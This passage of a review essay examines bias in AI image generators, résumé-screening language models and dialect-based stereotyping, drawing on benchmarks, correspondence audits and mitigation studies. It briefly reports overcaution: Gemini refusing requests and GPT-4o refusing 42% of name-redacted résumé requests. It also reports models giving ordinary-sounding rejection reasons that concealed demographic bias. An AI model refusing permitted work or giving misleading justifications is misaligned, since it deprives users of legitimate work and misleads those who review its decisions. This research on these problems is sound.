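A developer can instead retrain the generator. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a model towards a mix of people that its operator chooses, such as 75% young and 25% old, while also reducing gender and racial bias. This avoids rewriting each request, but changing the mix requires more training.

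*Fair Diffusion* (2023) steers pictures while the model generates them, pushing some towards "female" and others towards "male". The operator can change the proportions without retraining the model but needs access to the generation process, which customers of a closed product don't have. For closed models, *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) proposes processing the output so that the pictures a user receives follow a target mix.

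All of these methods need a target mix. *FairGen* (2025), which presents another steering method, explicitly leaves open what a fair mix would be. A fixed target also repeats Gemini's problem if the system applies it to popes and Vikings as well as doctors.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested whether a language model could tell such cases apart. They wrote 60 prompts, of which 20 leave race and gender open ("farmer"), 20 imply a gender ("pope") and 20 imply a race ("Maasai person"). Precision measures what share of the groups shown belong in the picture, and recall measures what share of the groups that belong are shown. A model that draws only men as farmers has perfect precision on gender but a recall of one half, while drawing popes of both sexes gives perfect recall but a precision of one half.

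Most of the nine generators had high precision and poor recall, so they tended to show too little diversity. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but most often added diversity where it did not belong. The researchers then tested three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered every picture at random, the second steered only the traits that the language model Llama 3 classified as open, and the third rewrote the prompt to include Llama 3's classification. The third scored highest on both precision and recall.

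Four of the five researchers had helped to develop Fair Diffusion, which makes their finding in favour of rewriting more credible. But the study used only 60 prompts, and its answer key is debatable because it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with an assigned race. The study also tested older generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3.

A product can also let users choose who appears in its images. A tool called DiffusionWorldViewer shows people the demographic mix a model produces and lets them adjust it, but this adds a step for someone who just wants a picture of a person walking a dog. Personalisation could remove that step, and The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users* describes a 2026 feature that draws on a user's Google data. Platformer had expected this kind of change to show people more of what they want to see, "for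 better and for worse". Personalisation may reduce complaints without changing users' assumptions about doctors or chief executives.

Using a language model to assess the context has the best experimental support of these options. It takes extra computing time, and developers still have to decide which traits a prompt leaves unspecified.

### When fairness requires telling groups apart

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see Gemini's soldiers as one result of a wider mistake of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. Some distinctions are factual or legal. The American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. Others depend on values, such as the view that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist. The researchers classed 32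 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models as rewarding models that ignore group differences.

They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four test facts, about religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four test values, about harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In half of each benchmark the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarise the results:

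difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was due)

Suppose a model picks the right group on 700 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 300 of the 1,000 that don't. It scores 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7 on difference awareness and 700 ÷ (700 + 300) = 0.7 on contextual awareness. A model that always answers "both the same" scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group can score up to 1.0 on difference awareness but no more than 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

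Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

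These were text models answering multiple-choice questions, and newer ones may do better. The result is still relevant to Gemini, because a blanket instruction to diversify, like a blanket instruction to be unbiased, doesn't specify when group differences matter.

The benchmarks about values face a stronger objection. One benchmark treats extra effort to recruit an underrepresented group as the right answer, which an opponent of affirmative action would call discrimination. Wang and colleagues accept that people will disagree, so they advise against averaging the eight scores and let users choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose. The objection largely doesn't apply to factual questions, such as who served in the German army in 1943.

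### Political bias or a careless fix

Many critics on the American right saw the pictures as proof of political bias. Elon Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". US federal orders on ideological neutrality in AI later took up the complaint. The pollster Nate Silver saw in the pictures a warning about giving so much power to a handful of engineers.

These critics were right that Google deliberately chose how Gemini would portray people. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, said that the company designed image generation to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". But the evidence does not show that Google meant to exclude white people. The company attributed the refusals to excessive caution, and AP's tests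 on unrelated subjects make that explanation plausible.

Others saw a careless fix for a real problem. Platformer argued that varied pictures make sense for a chatbot with users around the world, since it usually has no information about whom they expect to see. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told the newsletter that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. Hassabis said that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). This explanation fits the evidence better, especially since OpenAI's tests had already shown that more careful rewriting was possible, though slower.

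A more sceptical view is that better prompt rewriting would still leave the cause of the bias in place. Zajko (2025) argues in *Autocompleting inequality* that companies make such corrections mainly to protect their products from scandal, and that the corrections change what users see but not the prejudices in the training data. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* also doubts that changing prompts will be enough. Retraining on different pictures would change the data itself, but developers would still have to decide which mix of people to show.

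The software developer John Carmack proposed that companies publish the instructions and filters that guide their models. If Google had done this, outsiders could have checked whether it had told Gemini to avoid white people, and someone might have tested the instruction by requesting a picture of a German soldier before Gemini reached millions of users. Publication would not have settled whether Google's aim was right.

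## Language models screening identical résumés

Résumé screeners, unlike image generators, have selection rates that researchers can compare directly. The comparison needs no outside benchmark because two applicants with the same record should get the same answer. The standard test is the correspondence audit, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. In a 2026 audit of fourteen language models, the only model from 2023 favoured white applicants about as much as large American employers do. The later models slightly favoured Black applicants or showed no measurable preference.

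### The audit's origin in human hiring

Résumé-screening studies follow the design of a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively white or distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5% rate for Black names, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The difference in percentage points is called the callback gap.

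Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), applied the method to 108 of the country's largest companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs, usually four pairs per job, with a distinctively white name on one application in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

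Names can suggest class as well as race, so the researchers also compared individual first names within each race and sex. They found no significant differences, which makes race the more likely explanation for the gap.

Discrimination varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants can try a less biased employer, but that would be harder if many employers bought the same screening model, because they would all apply the same preference.

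### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues kept this design but replaced the employer with a language model. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, chosen to match the mix of firms in the 2022 experiment, and wrote four pairs of candidates for each posting. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. This gave 24,024 complete pairs for each model.

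In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". They then gave it the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by one candidate's profile. The prompt contained no instruction about fairness. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picked the most likely answer, and they turned off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer models.

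The gender comparison used pairs of male and female candidates of the same race, with 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. Positive numbers indicate a preference for white or male candidates, and negative numbers indicate a preference for Black or female ones. An asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
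|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
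| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, is the only model with a significant gap in favour of white or male candidates. Among the others, nine have a significant gap in favour of Black candidates and ten in favour of women. Testing so many models will produce some false positives. The small race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the small gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for this.

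### The arithmetic for GPT-3.5-turbo

Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer add nothing to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so:

callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division:

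McNemar's statistic = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would already be significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats every pair as independent, but each posting supplied four pairs, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They describe the gap as larger than that among human employers, citing an adjusted figure of 1.6 points for the employers. The headline figure in the 2022 experiment was 2.1 points, which is about equal to the model's gap. Either comparison is loose, because the employers contacted about 24% of applicants while GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%.

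### Whether such a gap fails the four-fifths rule

GPT-3.5-turbo had an overall callback rate of 91% and a gap of 2.12 percentage points, so it advanced about 92.1% of white candidates and 89.9% of Black ones. The impact ratio is 89.9 ÷ 92.1, or about 0.98, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the model rejected about 10.1% of Black candidates and 7.9% of white ones, so a Black candidate was about a quarter more likely to be rejected. The four-fifths rule doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only selection rates.

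Every racial gap in the audit would pass the rule. The lowest ratio is about 0.93, for Llama-3.1-8B, where white candidates are the less successful group. The 2022 results for large employers would also pass, at 0.92, but the 2004 callbacks would fail, at about 0.67.

Among the models, only Claude 3 Haiku fails, and only on gender. It advanced just 25% of candidates, so its gap of 5.80 points means it advanced roughly 22.1% of men and 27.9% of women, a ratio of 0.79. The same gap in a model that advanced 91% of candidates would give a ratio of 0.94 and pass. These ratios depend on the callback rates in the paper, which lists GPT-oss-120b at 13% in the race results and 45% in the gender results without explaining the difference. That model passes at either rate, since its lowest possible ratio is about 0.95, for gender at the 13% rate.

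Passing the four-fifths rule wouldn't make the practice lawful. The rule concerns disparate impact, whereas a decision that changes with the applicant's apparent race is disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues write that an employer who does this has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, though they doubt that an audit's statistics alone would win a case. In a class action against Workday, the parties dispute how this law applies to makers of screening software. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

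A model with an average gap near zero may still have responded to the names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured the white candidate in 871 of those 1,775 pairs and the Black candidate in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may be noise, because commercial models' answers can vary slightly even at temperature zero. The paper reports no reruns of identical profiles, which would show how much they vary.

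Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, similarly found that surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting across four recent open-weight models. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored one version of a weakened IT résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and at 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other cases favoured the protected group. Comparing group averages can't detect such arbitrary penalties, which are hardly better for the individual applicant than systematic ones.

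### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for white applicants from its training data, and that later rounds of post-training pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account well, moving from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and a negligible −0.14 in 2026.

Post-training is a plausible cause because developers use it to discourage prejudiced answers, and such corrections can go too far, as they did in Gemini's pictures. But the researchers did not test this explanation. They did not compare any model before and after post-training, and successive models also differ in training data, size and architecture. The 2023 generation consists of a single model. Meta's two models differ in both size and release date, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

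The evidence for a return to neutrality is even weaker. It comes mainly from GPT-5.4-mini, whereas GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates.

Gao and colleagues also note that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common mechanism. Nearly all of that correlation comes from GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the other twelve models with both results, the correlation calculated from the published gaps is about −0.07, which is practically zero. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gender gap but no significant racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap but a modest gender gap.

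GPT-3.5 did not favour men in every test either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested with JobFair, a 2024 benchmark. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), models chose among names from eight combinations of race and gender. GPT-3.5 preferred white women's names in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3, released in 2024, did so in 26. A model's release date therefore doesn't determine the direction of its bias, which evidently also depends on the task.

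Post-training is the best available guess at the cause, but nobody has tested this directly. The most direct test would be to run the same 24,024 pairs through an open model before and after post-training and compare the probability of "yes" each time.

### Earlier findings of bias towards white names

The best-known earlier result comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested a different kind of model. Its three embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan attached 120 first names to more than 500 résumés, compared these with job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés that matched each description most closely.

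White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

These findings depended on how common the names were. To imitate the American population, the researchers had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to a real pool of applicants, where a rare name can hurt its owner whatever the reason, but the second better separates the effect of race from that of familiarity.

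The study tested embedding models, which don't answer questions or make yes-or-no decisions, though it is sometimes read as evidence of how chatbots choose between applicants. The three models were built on a base model trained only to predict the next word, and then tuned mainly to match texts. Their preference for white names disappeared once the names were equally common; otherwise, it would have fit the idea that post-training for chatbots reversed the bias.

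### Favoured for the job, offered less pay

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate candidates, decide whether to hire them and suggest a salary. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower salaries on average. Across all industries, the difference was less than three cents on the dollar.

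The experiments date from a 2024 thesis, but a later study found the same pattern in salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which advanced more women than men in Gao and colleagues' audit, estimated $899 more for the male version when acting as a recruiter.

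The two versions differed in more than names, because the researchers also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the recruiter's estimate in three of four models, but raised the senior expert's estimate in only one model.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the 2026 studies found little benefit from it. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models for reasons and, separately, told them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither addition reliably reduced the gender differences, though asking for reasons cut the share of candidates the models hired by 15% to 40%.

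Hoffstedde and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale than the same résumés with men's names. When the models were instructed in Japanese to completely disregard name and gender, the difference was 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The team tried only one wording of the instruction, so a more effective one may exist.

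Earlier studies had reported that anti-bias instructions worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, attribute the discrepancy to the earlier prompts being too simple. They used four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models they tested.

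The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the anti-bias instructions were still there. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

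Every gap favoured Black or female candidates, and the largest was 12 points. Meta's page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the preference, but deleting them made little difference. This gives some support to the idea that the preference comes from the models' training. The results also make the small gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit less reassuring, because their prompt named the firm but did not describe its culture or a quota.

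A recruiter who read the model's written justification for each rejection would see only ordinary-sounding reasons, with no sign of bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for mentions of race or gender, and also had GPT-4o review them, but found none. This was true even for 63 résumés they examined especially closely, on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped with the demographic signal.

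### Removing the name

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used software to replace each name with a neutral marker before the résumé reached the model. This removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point advantage for women. Such a large reduction was to be expected, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Without it they were identical, so any remaining difference had to be noise. The experiment shows that the models were reacting to the names, but not how well the method works on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender.

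The redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which the marker replaced a name, so the researchers had to exclude the model from that analysis. An employer that introduced the same filter without testing it could lose a large share of its screening results.

Real résumés are full of proxies, details that reveal a trait without stating it. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Some versions named a historically Black college, either Howard University or Morehouse College, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The schools were of comparable standing and in the same two cities, which limits the influence of prestige and region. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

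Deleting college names as well would remove information that employers legitimately want, and the rest of the résumé could still reveal an applicant's gender or race. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered" and men's used "repaired" and "competed", and these differences correlated with hiring outcomes. Clubs, languages, career breaks and dialect can also be signals.

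Keita and colleagues found that where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on salary, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap. The descriptive wording, which would remain after those details were removed, accounted for the rest. The researchers inserted that wording and made it deliberately stereotypical, so the proportions may not hold for real applicants. Removing names is still worthwhile where a workable filter exists, because it takes away the most obvious signal and almost no relevant information.

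### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the signal inside the model, after it has read the résumé. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction among these numbers, so that text about men tends to lie further along it than text about women, or the reverse.

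The researchers found these directions by running the model on a set of artificial decision scenarios and subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other. They then located the midpoint between the two groups. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

edited activation = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length one, *v* · *u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If men average 4 on the gender direction and women average 2, *b* is 3. An activation at 4.3 moves down by 1.3 and one at 1.8 moves up by 1.2, so both end at 3. The parts of the activation at right angles to that direction stay the same. The method makes this correction at every layer and for every piece of text.

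In the four open-weight models, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. It is the only one of these remedies with evidence that it works against a proxy.

As a side effect, scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had initially shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

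The tests covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. Age, disability and other ethnic groups would need their own directions, and nobody knows yet whether editing many at once would damage a model's judgment of qualifications. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Employers can apply it to open-weight models they run themselves, but the developer would have to make the edit for models they use over the internet, such as GPT or Claude.

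## Prejudice triggered by dialect rather than by names

Removing the name from a job application does not remove the applicant's dialect. In 2024, researchers showed that dialect alone could lead language models to associate a writer with racist stereotypes, even when the same models described Black people favourably. They called bias in response to dialect covert and bias in descriptions of Black people overt. Later studies have found covert bias in newer models and in other languages. Most of these studies measure what a model associates with a text, which may differ from how a finished product treats people.

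### How matched guise probing works

African American English has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its speakers often face prejudice. In one experiment, listeners trusted a Black speaker's alibi less when the speaker gave it in the dialect.

Sociolinguists study attitudes toward dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called their version matched guise probing. In one pair of texts, neither of which mentions race, the African American English version begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the Standardized American English version begins "I am so happy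 when I wake up from a bad dream".

The researchers placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". For each adjective and each pair of texts they took the logarithm of a ratio, then averaged over all the pairs:

association = average of log (probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard text)

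If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.002 after the first text and 0.001 after the second, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English, a negative average means it associates the adjective more with standard English, and zero means dialect makes no difference.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets paired with standard English translations, and 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The pairs isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary. The unpaired tweets are closer to real use, where people who write differently also tend to write about different things. The main figures combine both sets, so subject matter may account for part of them, though the researchers report consistent results overall.

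The researchers tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now obsolete, and the first three predate modern chatbots, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933 to 1969 in which students chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. Researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 tied most closely to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' covert stereotypes were rated less favourable than those in any of the human studies. When the prompt named race instead, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

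In the employment test, the models linked standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and African American English with cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in entertainment. The more strongly the models linked a job with African American English, the lower its prestige tended to be in an American survey. The strength of this link explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

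Hofmann and colleagues also staged hypothetical trials in which the defendant's only statement was one of the same tweets, with no other evidence:

| Decision | African American English | Standardized American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, whose base version showed the opposite gap. The conviction test excluded T5 because its vocabulary lacked the necessary words.

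Single features of African American English, such as "finna" or the habitual "be", were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger associations. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and artificially garbled text, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors explained the stereotypes.

### What human feedback changed

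Hofmann and colleagues tested how post-training on human feedback affected dialect prejudice by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They averaged the favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named race, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect differed, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models' overt statements about race and their covert associations with dialect therefore widened.

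Their explanation is that developers recognise open racism and remove it, but do not train models to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research that supports this. Automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training data, leaving it as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. The reward models used in post-training also often score African American English lower than standard English.

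One pair of commercial models is weak evidence about a training method. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled test by training Llama 3 8B with three feedback methods and repeating one of them on Mistral. Covert associations hardly changed under any method, and longer training or different feedback data made little difference. Overt associations changed more easily.

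That supports the central claim, but other results differ from the 2024 findings. Llama 3 associated African American English with both very good and very bad traits, and standard English with neutral ones. Like every other model in that comparison, it had unfavourable overt associations with African Americans. The combination of favourable statements and hostile associations is therefore one of several patterns, and feedback training does not always produce it.

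### Newer models, other dialects

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they saw one tweet at a time, they still rated standard English more favorably, but most gaps were small to moderate. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was about 0.6 to 0.7 for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination". By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

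Showing the models both tweets at once widened the gaps, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for any tool that ranks candidates against each other. These ratings concern the tweet's content, whereas Hofmann and colleagues measured the probabilities of words describing the speaker, so the modest gaps do not prove that covert bias has shrunk since GPT-4.

Results for German dialects were much starker. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, passages by two writers, one in standard German and one in a dialect such as Bavarian or Alemannic. In one task, the models wrote short profiles of both writers and then recommended, for example, which one should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 indicating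 no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions related to education, meaning it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time.

The format probably inflates such figures, because a model that must send one writer to each stall can give the same answer every time even if its bias is slight. But the format does not explain the direction of the answers, and most models were more biased against real dialect than against standard German with deliberate errors. Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for English.

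Naming the dialect usually made the bias worse in the German study, and did so for two of the three models in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test. In 2024, by contrast, naming race led to favourable descriptions. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work concentrates on racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect. A model can therefore learn not to insult Black people and still call Bavarian speakers uneducated.

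Models can also favor a country's prestige dialect over its other dialects. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared Cairo's prestigious Egyptian Arabic with Sa'idi, the country's second most spoken dialect. They took 134 Sa'idi sentences and usually changed just one feature to its Cairene form. Four of five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. The models usually rated Sa'idi above invented, ungrammatical forms, so they were not treating it as ungrammatical. They also tended to do worse on exam questions containing Sa'idi features. Neither test measured what the models associated with Sa'idi speakers.

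### Attempts to reduce dialect bias

Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give an African American English tweet the same ratings as its standard English version. The training narrowed the rating gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, and the gains were less reliable when the model saw both versions together. Telling the models to rate fairly helped in many cases, but the results varied with the instruction's wording and from run to run.

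*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines a different fault, in which models reply to the dialect in standard English. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open-weight models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" as the better continuation. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations for the two dialects and added it to the activations at four layers while the model ran. This shifted the models towards the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative method did, with little damage to their standard English.

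Karvonen and Marks's edit for résumés removed the difference between groups, whereas this one pushes the model towards the dialect. It changes how the model words its output, which is separate from how the model judges a speaker. In the 2024 tests, larger models handled African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Not every Black user would want the dialect by default, either. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Black users are hurt by such corrections but want to choose when a model uses African American English.

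### Word-association tests

A second group of researchers found a similar split between what models state and what they associate, without using dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The bias score is:

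bias = (share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. On a scale where 0 is an even spread and 1 is complete stereotyping, the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1.

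Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Yet GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to single anyone out, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

In the accompanying decision test, the model wrote profiles of two people and divided two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one, and to have Ben lead a management workshop and Julia a wedding workshop. These biases were weaker than those in the word associations. When GPT-4 completed both tests in one prompt, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because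 GPT-4's word pairings were still in its context when it made the decision.

The pattern extends to other groups and some later models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) gave the word test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

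The most extreme racial result has an awkward alternative explanation, which is that "black" and "white" are also colours. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, whose team included Bai and Hofmann, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training:

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
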